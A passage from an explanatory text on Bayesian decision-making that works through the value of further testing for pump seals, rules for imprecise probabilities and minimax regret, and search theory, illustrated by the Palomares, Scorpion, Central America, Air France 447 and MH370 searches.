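A further test of ten seals would leave θ uncertain, and it has value only if it might change the decision. If four seals failed, the engineer's posterior mean would be 9/40, or 0.225, and the company would keep the old seal. With three failures, the mean would be exactly 0.20, and with fewer the company would adopt the new seal as planned. The probability of four or more failures is about 0.10. To value the test, the analyst multiplies the probability of each of these results by the loss that keeping the old seal would avoid, then adds the products to get about 3,500.

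The company can compare test sizes in the same way. Suppose testing costs 100 per seal and the results arrive before the company has to choose.

| Further seals tested | Failures needed to change the decision | Value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 6 | 6,100 | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| 40 | 10 | 8,750 | 4,000 | 4,750 |
| 100 | 22 | 11,550 | 10,000 | 1,550 |

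Each additional seal adds less than the one before, and the best size is near 40. Similar reasoning can guide the search for a wreck or the size of a clinical trial.

The value of the original ten-seal test, calculated in the same way, depends heavily on the prior. Before that test, the engineer would have changed the decision only after five or more failures, which had a probability of about 0.01, so the test was worth about 460. The colleague with the flat prior expected to keep the old seal but would have switched after zero or one failure, so the test was worth about 13,600. An overconfident prior can therefore distort the decision and also make the evidence that could correct it seem to be worth little.

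If another test takes a year and the company keeps using the old seals meanwhile, it also gives up the expected saving of 33,300, which is more than even perfect information is worth for one year's fleet. If it can easily switch back, it would do better to fit the new seals now and count the failures. A hundred seals in service would provide at least as much evidence as the largest test in the table, at almost no extra cost. Lindley cites a theorem that free information never reduces expected utility.

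Rothery and colleagues multiply the value of information by the number of people or items the decision will affect, and discount later benefits. They recommend including uncertainty about the model itself, because leaving it out treats the model as perfect. For the seals, that would include doubt about whether the rig predicts failures in service.

### When the experts disagree

After the test, the mechanic's posterior mean is 0.30, so the mechanic expects the new seals to cost 100,000 more than the old ones. The engineer expects them to save 33,300. Both pooled distributions have posterior means above 0.20, so they favour the old seal. If the experts' distributions had led to the same choice, the company would not have needed to resolve the disagreement, so it is worth working out the decision for each expert before arguing about weights.

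Disagreement about values is harder to handle. Lindley's argument for maximising expected utility covers a single decision maker or a group with a common purpose, but not people in conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish about groups whose members differ in both probabilities and utilities. It shows that the only way for such a group to choose one set of probabilities and utilities that always respects unanimous preferences is to adopt one member's outright, not a compromise. The company can avoid this difficulty by making one manager responsible for the values and the final choice, and by recording the experts' separate answers.

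### When the probabilities are too vague

The manager may feel that no single distribution is justified, and that the posterior mean could be anywhere between the engineer's 0.167 and the mechanic's 0.30. The new seals' expected loss is then between 166,700 and 300,000, a range that includes the old seals' 200,000. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases. Γ-maximin chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss, which is the old seal, and Γ-maximax chooses the one with the lowest best-case expected loss, which is the new seal. Maximality rejects an action only if some other action is better under every probability in the set, so here it allows both.

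Γ-maximin can select an option that doesn't have the highest expected payment under any of the probabilities being considered. In Troffaes's example, a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and there are six bets. Γ-maximin selects the bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, but for every probability in the range, one of the other bets has a higher expected payment.

Lindley saw no need for such ranges, as he had never met a problem that a single probability handled badly and a pair of probabilities would fix. The philosopher Adam Elga objected that ranges can permit foolish sequences of choices. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If your probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1, you may refuse both bets, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5.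 Some rules for imprecise probabilities do forbid refusing both, as Elga later acknowledged, but they have odd consequences in other cases.

Evidence can also affect ranges of probabilities in strange ways. If your range for a hypothesis runs from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence may never narrow it. In other cases, a seemingly irrelevant observation can widen a precise probability of one half to the whole range, which casts doubt on the theorem about free information.

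Another approach, minimax regret, chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best action available in the same state of the world. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that, for a rule that uses data to choose between two actions, regret is the probability of choosing wrongly times the extra loss from that mistake.

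Suppose the manager will say only that θ lies between 0.05 and 0.40. Keeping the old seals could then cost up to 150,000 more than fitting new ones, and fitting new ones could cost up to 200,000 more than keeping the old. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that the minimax-regret rule always splits or randomises such a choice when either is allowed. Here it puts new seals in about 43 pumps and old ones in 57, which limits the regret to about 86,000. Someone with a single probability distribution would split the fleet only if the two seals had exactly equal expected losses, or if they could learn something useful from using both.

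*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) accepts a subjective prior that the decision maker finds credible, and recommends judging decisions by their maximum regret when there isn't one. It argues against default priors because nobody agrees on which to use and the choice affects the decision. But minimax regret also depends on an arbitrary input, here the upper limit for θ. If the manager raised that limit from 0.40 to 0.60, the number of new seals would fall from 43 to 27, even though nobody had said how plausible the extra values were.

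*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) criticises minimax regret for another reason, giving an example in which the rule, chosen before the data arrive, withholds a treatment that the results support. Only a prior concentrated on effects that the data make highly implausible could justify withholding it afterwards. The paper calls the rule "too conservative" in this case, though minimax regret is often less cautious than a standard 5 per cent test.

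## How to plan a search for a lost object

The pump company chose a seal once a year, but a team looking for a sunken ship has to choose where to search every day, because a day's work covers only a small part of the seabed and a day without a find is new evidence about where the ship lies. Search theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with such choices. Its priors are usually subjective, because each loss happens only once.

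### From scenarios to a map

Reports about a loss often contradict each other, as Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) note in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. Planners sort the reports into scenarios, each a self-consistent account of what happened. For each scenario, they work out a probability distribution for the object's position, usually by simulation. They weight each scenario by their probability that it is true, and the weighted average of the distributions is the prior map.

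Suppose a freighter stops answering its radio in a storm. It may have sunk at once, or lost its engine and drifted for hours before sinking. Search planners divide the seabed into three cells.

| Scenario | Weight | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sank at once | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Drifted first | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Prior map | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

This is the linear pool again, with scenarios in place of experts. The team then searches where it has the best chance of success, given the map and the team's instruments. If it finds nothing, it updates the map and searches again, until it finds the ship or runs out of money.

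### Updating after a failed search

The update needs one more judgement, the detection probability, which is the chance that a search of the right place would find the object. If cell j has probability p_j and the team has searched it with detection probability d_j, Bayes' rule gives

new p_j = p_j(1 − d_j) / Σ p_k(1 − d_k)

where the sum covers all the cells, and d is zero for any cell that nobody has searched. Suppose the team searches cell A with a detection probability of 0.8. The numerators are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by that total gives 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, so B is now the best place to look. If the detection probability was only 0.4, the new probabilities are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and going back to A is as good as moving to B.

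The failed search of A also changes the planners' opinion of what happened. With a detection probability of 0.8, the chance of finding nothing there was 0.44 if the freighter sank at once and 0.84 if it drifted. The planners' probability that it sank at once therefore falls from 0.60 to 0.44.

Overestimating the detection probability can lead searchers away from the right place. Suppose they believe it is 0.8 in every cell, but rocks on the seabed reduce it to 0.4. They will search B and C before returning to A, even if the freighter is there. After searching each cell once, they will think they had a 0.80 chance of finding it, when the true figure was 0.40. The error is worse if they think the freighter might be outside all three cells. If they gave that a probability of 0.10 at the start, they would now raise it to 0.36, when the correct figure is 0.16, and they might move the whole expedition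 as a result.

Planners can also overestimate the value of searching the same cell twice. Suppose the wreck is in the cell being searched, but there is an even chance that it lies in a ravine where sonar cannot detect it. Otherwise, each search has a 0.8 chance of detecting it. The first search then has a 0.4 chance of success. If it fails, the wreck is more likely to be in the ravine, and a second search has only a 0.13 chance. Planners who treated the two searches as independent would calculate a combined detection probability of 0.64 instead of 0.48.

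Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, notes that the standard optimal plan maximises the subjective probability of detection at every moment. This plan is the best one given the searchers' beliefs, but it may not be the best one for the wreck's actual location.

### Dividing limited time

Bernard Koopman and colleagues developed search theory in the US Navy's anti-submarine research group during the Second World War. Lawrence Stone, a mathematician who worked on several of the searches described below, later extended it. In the basic problem, the team has T hours and must decide how many hours, z_j, to spend in each cell. If b_j(z_j) is the detection probability after z_j hours in cell j, the aim is to maximise

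Σ p_j b_j(z_j), subject to Σ z_j ≤ T

Koopman assumed an exponential detection function, b(z) = 1 − e^(−Kz), under which each further hour in a cell adds less to the probability of detection than the one before. If K is 0.1 per hour in all three cells, five hours in the right cell give a detection probability of about 0.4, and sixteen hours give about 0.8.

The next hour in cell j is worth about K p_j e^(−K z_j), so the team should always work where this is largest. It starts in A and stays for 5.1 hours, by which time A's remaining probability has fallen to the level of B's. It then divides its time equally between A and B for another 8.1 hours, until both match C, and after that it divides its time between all three. In general,

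z_j = (1/K) ln(K p_j / λ)

for every cell where this is positive, and zero elsewhere. The constant λ is whatever value makes the hours add up to T.

| Plan for 20 hours | Hours in A, B and C | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 11.4, 6.3, 2.3 | 0.521 |
| In proportion to the map | 10, 6, 4 | 0.517 |
| Equal | 6.7 each | 0.487 |
| Everything in A | 20, 0, 0 | 0.432 |

Small departures from the optimal plan make little difference here, so a simple proportional rule does almost as well. The formula matters more when some cells are harder to search than others. If B were smooth mud where the sonar worked twice as fast, the first hour in B would have about a 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 chance of finding the object, against 0.05 in A, so the team should start in B even though the object is less likely to be there.

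The team does not need to know in advance how long its money will last. Richardson explains in *Search Theory* (1986) that if the object stays still and extra effort brings diminishing returns, making the best use of each successive stretch of time also makes the best use of the total time.

Koopman also solved the case of a map without cells, where the probability falls away from a central point as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction. If the instruments sweep an area R per hour, the best plan after T hours has covered a disc of radius r, where

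r² = 2σ√(RT/π)

The disc grows over time, and the team keeps re-searching its centre. With σ at 5 nautical miles and R at 2 square nautical miles per hour, the disc has a radius of 8.9 nautical miles after 100 hours, and the probability of success is 0.47. After 400 hours, the radius is 12.6 nautical miles and the probability is 0.83. The expected time to find the object is 6πσ²/R, or 236 hours. Because σ is squared, evidence that halved it would cut this to 59 hours, so a few weeks of archival research can shorten the search more than a better ship would.

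The plan changes if the team only needs to state where the object is. Jay Kadane showed that in many of these cases the best plan is to search everywhere except the most probable cell, and to name that cell if the search fails. With 20 hours to look for the freighter, this plan gives a 0.82 chance of naming the right cell, compared with 0.68 for following the optimal detection plan and then guessing.

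Koopman objected to subjective probabilities. Samuelson's profile of Stone, *Search Theory: Search & research*, quotes Stone's reply that the results are hard to apply without subjective probabilities.

### The Coast Guard's planning system

The US Coast Guard has planned searches by computer in this way since 1974. *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) describes the Coast Guard's current program, SAROPS, which it adopted in January 2007. The main difficulty is that people and boats drift.

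The user enters scenarios and their weights. A scenario can be as simple as a last known position and time, each with an uncertainty, or it can be a voyage through a series of areas. The program then simulates 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 possible paths, called "particles", for each scenario. The user can also mark hazards, which are places and times where trouble is 3, 5 or 10 times as likely as elsewhere. If a boat would have spent two hours of a ten-hour voyage in a hazard where trouble is 5 times as likely, the probability that the trouble began there is 10/18, or 0.56, instead of the 0.20 it would be without the hazard.

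Once a particle is in distress, currents carry it at the speed of the water. Wind also pushes it, by an amount that depends on the type of object, since a life raft catches far more wind than a person in the water. At every time step, the program adds random variation to the wind and current.

After a failed search, the program calculates how close each leg of the searchers' route came to each particle and the chance of detection at that distance. If an aircraft passed a particle twice, with detection probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the program multiplies that particle's weight by the probability that both passes would miss, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and then rescales all the weights. This treats the legs as independent, the assumption that failed in the ravine.

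A failed search also changes the probabilities for the type of object. Suppose the missing person is equally likely to be on a raft or in the water, and a search would have found a raft with probability 0.8 but a swimmer with probability 0.2. After the search fails, the probability that the person is in the water is 0.80. The program then recommends the routes that add most to the probability of detection, which is not always the right goal. Stone told Samuelson that looking for the swimmer first gives the better chance of saving a life, even though looking for the raft first might give the better chance of a find.

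In July 2013 the lobsterman John Aldridge fell from a boat off Long Island during the night while the other man aboard slept. Gurley and Stone (2016) credit SAROPS with helping to save him. He had spent almost 12 hours in the water, according to Metron's *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman*. Metron is Stone's company and built the part of the program that makes the maps. We can't tell from one rescue what would have happened without the program. Stone also told Samuelson about a comparison from around 1980, when the US Navy planned some aircraft searches for submarines by hand and others with a similar program. The probability of detection was about twice as high with the program. This comparison is stronger evidence, but it is fair only if the two sets of missions were equally difficult.

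### The hydrogen bomb off Palomares

On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over south-eastern Spain. Searchers soon found three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs on land near the village of Palomares, but not the fourth. A fisherman, Francisco Simó Orts, had seen something fall into the sea, which Time's *Spain the bomb is found* reported as "another parachute with half a man". Other witnesses were equally sure the bomb had fallen elsewhere.

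According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, two minesweepers searched the fisherman's spot on 21 January and found nothing, and officials dismissed his report because all the airmen were accounted for. The next day the Pentagon called John Craven, a Navy scientist. Craven's group of mathematicians, submariners and salvage experts listed ways the bomb might have fallen and weighed them by betting. They favoured a deep ravine far from the aircraft's wreckage. This made the fisherman's account more credible, since the "half a man" could have been a bomb hanging from its own parachute.

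On 1 March the crew of the small submersible *Alvin* were checking a sonar contact when they saw a long furrow on a steep slope. They had to surface before reaching its end, and took 12 days to find the furrow again. On 15 March they followed it to the bomb, 2,550 feet down.

The Navy had already looked at the fisherman's spot before Craven's group existed, and the last steps to the bomb depended on a sonar contact and a furrow. Popular versions give the mathematics more credit. The National Interest's *In 1966, a U.S. Thermonuclear Bomb Suddenly Went Missing* places the fisherman's spot on a high-probability patch of Craven's "latest recalculated map", as if the map had directed *Alvin* to the bomb. *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search Era* (Brundage, 1988), a history of the Naval Research Laboratory's searches, reprints an account by the team on the laboratory's ship *Mizar*. *Mizar* was searching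 near the fisherman's position, and *Alvin* found the bomb a short distance outside the area that *Mizar* was then covering.

The analysts did make one well-documented contribution, a way to measure progress. They multiplied each cell's prior probability by the detection probability achieved there so far and added up the results. For the freighter, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 after the first search of cell A. An admiral can use this figure to tell whether a search that has found nothing has been thorough or has barely begun.

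### The submarine *Scorpion*

The nuclear submarine USS *Scorpion* disappeared in the Atlantic in May 1968. Craven and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, described how it might have been lost, and Henry Richardson, who had worked on the Palomares search, produced the probability map. Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, report that the map combined nine scenarios, using weights that other people had supplied. The wreck was found within 260 yards of the most probable cell.

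The wreck lay 260 yards from the highest point of a weighted mixture of simulated distributions. In a well-known retelling, Craven instead asked a group of experts to guess the position, and the average of their guesses was almost exactly right. An average position could have fallen between two scenarios, in a place where neither made the wreck likely.

The wreck's closeness to the peak was also partly luck. If the map had been a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one nautical mile, the wreck would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of lying within 260 yards of the peak. One such hit is weak evidence about whether the nine weights were well calibrated.

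The map also did not lead the searchers straight to the wreck. *Mizar* sailed on 2 June and found the hull on 28 October. Stone, who spent seven weeks aboard, recalled that the sonar was poor, the team had trouble navigating the sled that carried the instruments, and only the camera worked well. The camera photographed a circle 100 feet across as the ship moved at about one knot. *Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (Keller, 2015) gives the final search area as 12 by 10 nautical miles. That camera would have needed about 300 days of continuous work to cover it.

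Brundage also blames the analysis. Early in the search, the camera photographed a bent piece of sheet metal. The team could not identify it as part of *Scorpion* and moved on. When the team returned to the vicinity, it found the hull within days. Brundage considers the weighting of clues found during a search a major weakness of such calculations. He writes that the metal did not get the weight it deserved and "five months were wasted".

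The rule for failed searches does not cover a find like this. The planners must also judge how much more probable such a fragment would be if the wreck were nearby than if it were elsewhere. Suppose the freighter team's failed search of cell A has lowered the probability that the wreck is there to 0.17, and the team then notices a scrap of metal in photographs of A. If the scrap is 20 times as probable with the wreck in A as with the wreck elsewhere, the probability rises to 0.80, and the team should stay. If it is only twice as probable, because ships often drop rubbish there, the probability rises to 0.29, and the team should still move to B.

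Brundage, a member of the laboratory's own search team, was writing twenty years later and knew where the wreck was. During the search, a natural magnetic outcrop in the same area was producing signals like those of a man-made object, so the evidence was less clear than it looks now. His criticism is still compatible with the 260 yards, because a good prior map does not help much if the searchers give too much weight to an empty search near its peak or too little to what they find there.

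Other searches by *Mizar* suggest that success depended heavily on the equipment and the initial information. In 1964 its crew found the submarine *Thresher* in two days, after a summer of failed searches with worse ships and instruments. In 1969 they found the sunken *Alvin* in four days, helped by a chart its operators had made before leaving the site. In 1970 they searched for the French submarine *Minerve* for 16 days without finding it, because the reports of its loss did not narrow the search to a small enough area.

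### The SS *Central America*

The steamship *Central America* sank in a hurricane in 1857 with tons of Californian gold. Stone (1992), in *Search for the SS Central America*, describes being asked in 1985 to produce a probability distribution for the wreck's position. Metron's *How to find a sunken ship of gold* explains that the evidence included the last position the captain recorded. No one could question the witnesses by then, so the analysis relied on judging how wrong their reports might be.

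A group of investors led by Tommy Thompson used the map to plan the search. Outside's *Billion Dollar Boat* describes Thompson's crew setting out again in September 1988, when the search had already taken two seasons, nearly six months at sea and more than $4.5 million. Thompson was far from certain that he was any closer to the gold. Keller dates the discovery to that year, although Samuelson puts it in 1987, and the group recovered a ton of gold in 1989. The map had made a search of deep water feasible, but the team still needed three summers. Stone (2010) later criticised the analysis using information that had emerged since the 1992 article.

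## Two lost aircraft: Air France 447 and MH370

Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic early on 1 June 2009, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. Searchers found floating debris on the sixth day, but three underwater searches failed to find the wreck. In July 2010 the French air accident investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), asked Stone's company, Metron, for a probability map of where the wreck might be. The next search started near the middle of that map and found the wreck in a week. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in 2014. Analysts used similar methods and a more elaborate model to look for it, but the wreck is still missing.

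### The prior map for flight 447

Air France 447 reported its position by satellite every ten minutes, and its messages stopped about four minutes after the last report. The BEA calculated that it could not have flown more than 40 nautical miles from that position, so it had to be within a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. Stone and colleagues gave everywhere outside the circle a probability of zero. Inside it, they combined three distributions, with weights they chose after talking to the BEA's analysts.

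The first, with a weight of 0.35, spreads the probability evenly over the circle. The second, also weighted 0.35, comes from nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising height. After an adjustment for height, all nine came down within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. The analysts represented this as a normal distribution around the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles in each direction. Under this distribution, the wreck has a 0.54 chance of lying within 10 nautical miles of the last known position, compared with 0.06 under the even spread. The high probability near the centre therefore depended mostly on nine accidents and a judgement that this one resembled them.

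The third distribution, weighted 0.30, came from the bodies that ships recovered between 6 and 10 June. For each group of bodies, the analysts simulated 16,000 drifting objects and ran the winds and currents backwards, hour by hour, to the time of the crash. Few measurements of the currents were available for that part of the ocean, and a steady error of a third of a knot adds up to 40 nautical miles over five days. This distribution therefore spread far beyond the circle, and the analysts gave it the lowest weight.

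### Four failed searches

The analysts then updated the map for each failed search in turn. The right-hand column below gives their estimate of the chance that the underwater searches would have found the wreck by then.

| Failed search | Detection probability where it looked | Chance of success so far |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships, 1–6 June 2009 | 0.30 at most | |
| Listening for beacons, June–July 2009 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
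| Sonar, August 2009 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Sonar, April–May 2010 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

For the surface search, the analysts used a modified version of SAROPS, the Coast Guard's planning program. They assumed the debris was as easy to see as a four-person life raft, because the largest piece, a galley, was about that size. Under these assumptions, the searchers should have found something sooner, so the analysts judged there was a 0.7 chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. If q is the probability that a working search would have missed the debris from a crash at a given place, the probability of missing it becomes 0.7 + 0.3q. A place where a working search would certainly have seen debris therefore keeps 70 per cent of its weight.

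This is a sensible response to a surprising result, but it also changes the likelihood after seeing the data. The records of this step also disagree. In *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues mixed the map that followed the surface search, weighted 0.3, with the flight-based prior alone, weighted 0.7, because they distrusted the estimates of the currents. That cuts the weight of the drift distribution from about 0.30 to about 0.09, a reduction that the later account does not make.

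Next came the beacons. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders had one, which should have sent out a sound signal on contact with water. For 31 days, two ships towed listening equipment along the planned route, and the analysts gave it a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres. They also gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the probability of hearing at least one was

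0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.92

where 0.64 is the chance that both survived and 0.32 the chance that exactly one did. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. The analysts gave these cases weights of 0.25 and 0.75, which produces 0.77. The 2014 paper attributes the figure of 0.8 to beacons in earlier crashes, and the earlier paper to the state of the recovered wreckage and a discussion with the BEA.

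For the sonar searches, they used a detection probability of 0.9 because the equipment had picked up objects as small as oil drums.

### Silent beacons

The beacon search had covered the centre of the circle, so its failure lowered the probability that the wreck was there. The analysts had doubts about the beacons and drew a second map that ignored that search. On 3 April 2011 searchers found the wreck about 14,000 feet down, 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. It lay in an area that the beacon search had covered thoroughly and that had a high probability on the second map. The BEA later recovered a recorder with its beacon attached, and the beacon stayed silent even with a fully charged battery.

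Stone and colleagues write that it would have been better to calculate a joint distribution for the wreck's position and the state of the beacons. With the same inputs, this would have given the same main map, because the figure of 0.77 already averages over the possibility that both beacons were dead. But it would also have updated the probability that both were dead, which their figures imply was 0.16 before the search. Dead beacons would make the search fail for certain, and its overall chance of failing was 0.59, so the failure raises the probability to 0.16/0.59, or 0.27. If the wreck was inside the area the ships covered, the probability rises to 0.16/0.23, or 0.70. An investigator who had other reasons to favour the centre should therefore have concluded that the beacons were probably dead.

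A joint model also lets analysts express doubts between the two extremes. Suppose the area that the ships covered had a probability of 0.5 before the beacon search. With a detection probability of 0.77, the failed search reduces the area's probability to 0.19. If the analysts had given a 50% chance that both beacons were dead, the detection probability would have been about 0.45 and the area's probability would have fallen to 0.35. Ignoring the beacon search, as in the second map, leaves it at 0.50.

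Stone and colleagues also regret how they used the drifting bodies. They had treated the drift calculation as one of three alternative accounts of where the aircraft fell, but the bodies were evidence about the same crash as the other two accounts. They say it would have been more appropriate to average the first two distributions with equal weight, then multiply the result by the drift calculation as a likelihood.

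If the drift calculation makes a place almost impossible, the mixture still keeps 70 per cent of the weight that the other distributions give it, whereas multiplication nearly eliminates it. Multiplying is correct if the analysts described the uncertainty in the currents honestly. If they were overconfident, the mixture does less damage, much as a robust mixture protects the pump company from a misguided engineer.

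### Did the planning of 2010 cost a year?

Stone and colleagues conclude that the failure to use a Bayesian approach in planning the 2010 search delayed the discovery by up to a year. Oceanographers largely chose the area for that search. They traced debris back through the estimated currents, removed paths they considered outliers and drew a rectangle north and west of the last known position. They described it as a 95 per cent confidence zone, but the wreck was outside it. A search that started at the last known position in April 2010 would probably have succeeded that spring. Evidence for starting there was already available from a study of earlier accidents that Russian investigators had presented in October 2009.

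It is less clear that a Bayesian map would have led the ships there. Metron was advising the BEA in 2009, and the BEA saw its analysis of the beacon search while planning the August sonar search. That search covered three cells south of the last position, the farthest 36 nautical miles away. A map drawn in early 2010 would also have lowered the probability at the centre because the beacon search had found nothing there, unless the analysts already doubted that the beacons had worked. Some of the information behind the eventual map, including the revised current estimates, did not appear until that summer.

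A simpler plan might also have worked. The area within 10 nautical miles of the last position is about 1,100 square kilometres, a quarter of what one of the two sonar teams covered in 2010. Anyone who knew about the nine accidents and distrusted the beacons could have searched there without using Bayes' rule, but nobody did for nearly two years. Metron's analysis gave the beacons a stated probability of working, which made it easier to consider what would follow if they had failed. The analysts blame the beacons for the length of the search, so the planning could have delayed the discovery by at most a year, and perhaps by much less.

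### What MH370's satellite signals reveal

MH370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people aboard, left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 7 March 2014 (UTC). It disappeared from air traffic controllers' screens 39 minutes later. Military radar tracked it back across Malaysia and up the Strait of Malacca until 18:22 UTC. It flew on for about six more hours, and about once an hour its satellite terminal answered an automatic check from a ground station in Perth.

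The messages did not include the aircraft's position, but the ground station recorded each one's arrival time and frequency. This practice began after the loss of flight 447 to help locate missing aircraft. *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* (Davey, Gordon and colleagues, 2016) explains how Australian defence scientists used these records to produce a probability map.

The arrival time shows how far the aircraft was from the satellite, because the signal travels at the speed of light. The places on the Earth's surface at a given distance from the satellite form a circle, and the aircraft could have reached only an arc of it. On earlier flights of the same aircraft, the timing errors had a standard deviation of 29 microseconds, equivalent to about 4 kilometres. The last message, at 00:19, therefore placed the aircraft close to a known arc but did not show where along it.

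The frequency depended on how the aircraft was moving, just as a siren's pitch depends on whether the ambulance is approaching. The terminal corrected for the aircraft's motion, but the correction treated the satellite as stationary and the aircraft as flying level. The satellite was drifting slightly, which left a small error that varied with the aircraft's speed and direction. One reading determines the speed only to within about 50 knots and the direction to within about 40 degrees. The frequency was mainly useful for choosing between north and south, since the timing data fitted both. At 18:28 it still matched the course on the radar. By 18:39, when an unanswered telephone call reached the aircraft, the frequency matched only southerly courses, and predictions for northerly courses were off by more than ten standard deviations.

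### The flight model and the descent

The analysts based the prior on military radar, starting from the aircraft's position at 18:02 with a standard deviation of half a nautical mile. They did not use the figures from the last radar contact, at 18:22, because the contact was at very long range and the figures were probably inaccurate. They treated all speeds from 0.73 to 0.84 times the speed of sound as equally likely, because experts thought the fuel could have lasted long enough in that range.

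A computer then simulated a very large number of flights. Each aircraft cruised in one of five autopilot modes, with small random variations in speed and direction and an allowance for errors in the wind data. It turned, climbed, descended or changed speed at random times, and the average time between these changes could be from six minutes to ten hours. The program weighted each flight by how well it matched the timing and frequency records, dropped most of the poor matches and made more variations of the good ones.

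The simulated flights that best matched the satellite data turned south between 18:28 and 18:39 and then flew nearly straight. The model allowed dozens of turns, but a random series of turns rarely puts an aircraft on the right arc every hour.

Davey and colleagues varied many of their assumptions and found that two made a significant difference. One was the range of speeds, because slower flights cross the last arc farther north and faster ones farther south. The other was what happened after the final message, when the aircraft was still in the air and had probably run out of fuel. Both assumptions depended heavily on expert judgement.

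Australian accident investigators supplied the judgement about the descent. In simulators, an aircraft with nobody at the controls usually hit the water within 15 nautical miles of where its descent began. The analysts therefore spread each simulated flight's final position evenly over a disc of that radius, and made the probability beyond the disc fall off as a normal curve with a standard deviation of 30 nautical miles. By a rough calculation, this puts about a quarter of the probability more than 40 nautical miles from the arc. A pilot could have glided the aircraft about 100 nautical miles, and allowing for that would have made the search area much larger.

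### Sixty tests on six flights

The analysts tested the method on six flights whose routes they knew, four of them earlier flights by the same aircraft and two that were in the air at the same time as MH370. For each flight they made ten sets of data by keeping roughly one satellite message an hour and hiding the rest. They then compared the map the method produced with the position the aircraft had reported.

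In all 60 runs, the true position was inside the smallest region that held 85 per cent of the map's probability. With perfectly calibrated maps, this would have happened in about 51 runs. Davey and colleagues conclude that the maps were slightly too spread out, but they preferred this to missing the aircraft.

The 60 runs are weaker evidence than 60 independent tests would be, because the ten runs on each flight share its route, its winds and sometimes the same messages. If the maps were perfectly calibrated and the runs were independent, the probability that the 85 per cent region would contain the aircraft in all 60 would be about 0.00006. For six independent flights, the probability is 0.38, so the result is no sign of excessive caution. It also doesn't rule out overconfidence. If the region really contained the aircraft only 70 per cent of the time, it would still contain it on all six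 flights with a probability of 0.12.

The tests also left out take-off and landing, and all six used ordinary passenger flights. The results are good evidence that the satellite data can locate a cruising airliner, but they do not test the descent or show whether the radar track belonged to MH370. In a separate check, the analysts started the simulation at 17:01, before the aircraft turned back, and left out the radar data. The simulated flights still ended in the same broad region, although some ended at its northern edge.

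In July 2015, 508 days after the loss of MH370, part of the aircraft's wing, a flaperon, washed up on the island of Réunion. Davey and colleagues used 30 years of data from drifting buoys to estimate the probability that an object from each part of the ocean would reach Réunion in that time, then multiplied their probability map by the result. Stone and colleagues wished they had treated the drifting bodies from Air France 447 in the same way. The calculation shifted the probability very slightly north. Davey and colleagues did not put a number on the absence of other debris, because they could not judge how many pieces had floated or how likely people were to recognise one on a beach.

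### Search after search

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) ran the underwater search and consulted the BEA about flight 447 when planning it. The ATSB required equipment that could detect an object of two cubic metres, roughly the size of an engine, and tested each sonar system on targets it had placed on the seabed. The search area grew to 120,000 square kilometres, about seven times the area of the circle for flight 447, and extended up to 40 nautical miles on either side of the arc in the highest-priority areas. The ships' towed sonar covered about 97 per cent of the seabed in the search area and missed the rest because the ground was steep or awkward. Analysts marked 646 objects and considered only two highly promising, which were a shipwreck and a field of rocks.

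In November 2016, with the search almost complete, the ATSB asked experts to review all the evidence. In ATSB's *MH370* (2016), they reported a high degree of confidence that the searched area did not contain the aircraft. The report includes a residual probability map, which shows how likely the aircraft is to be in each location given the failed search. The experts used the satellite and drift evidence together to choose a further 25,000 square kilometres as the most probable area. They concluded that if a search there also failed, they would have no promising areas left. The governments suspended the search in January 2017 without searching that area.

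Malaysia then hired Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, which began with the experts' area in 2018 and continued north along the arc, but found nothing. Bickerton reports in *Map Shows Latest MH370 Search as Operation Resumes* that the company would have received between $20 million and $70 million for finding the aircraft and nothing otherwise. Under a second contract, for a flat $70 million, it began a new search in March 2025. By January 2026 it had covered 7,571 square kilometres, about half the new area, without finding the aircraft.

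In June 2026 Malaysia extended the contract by a year. *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (Gartland, 2026) reports that the search began again on 6 December and will take 60 days in total, with interruptions. The search area is about 7,430 square kilometres, which matches the area that remained.

### Failed searches as evidence against the model

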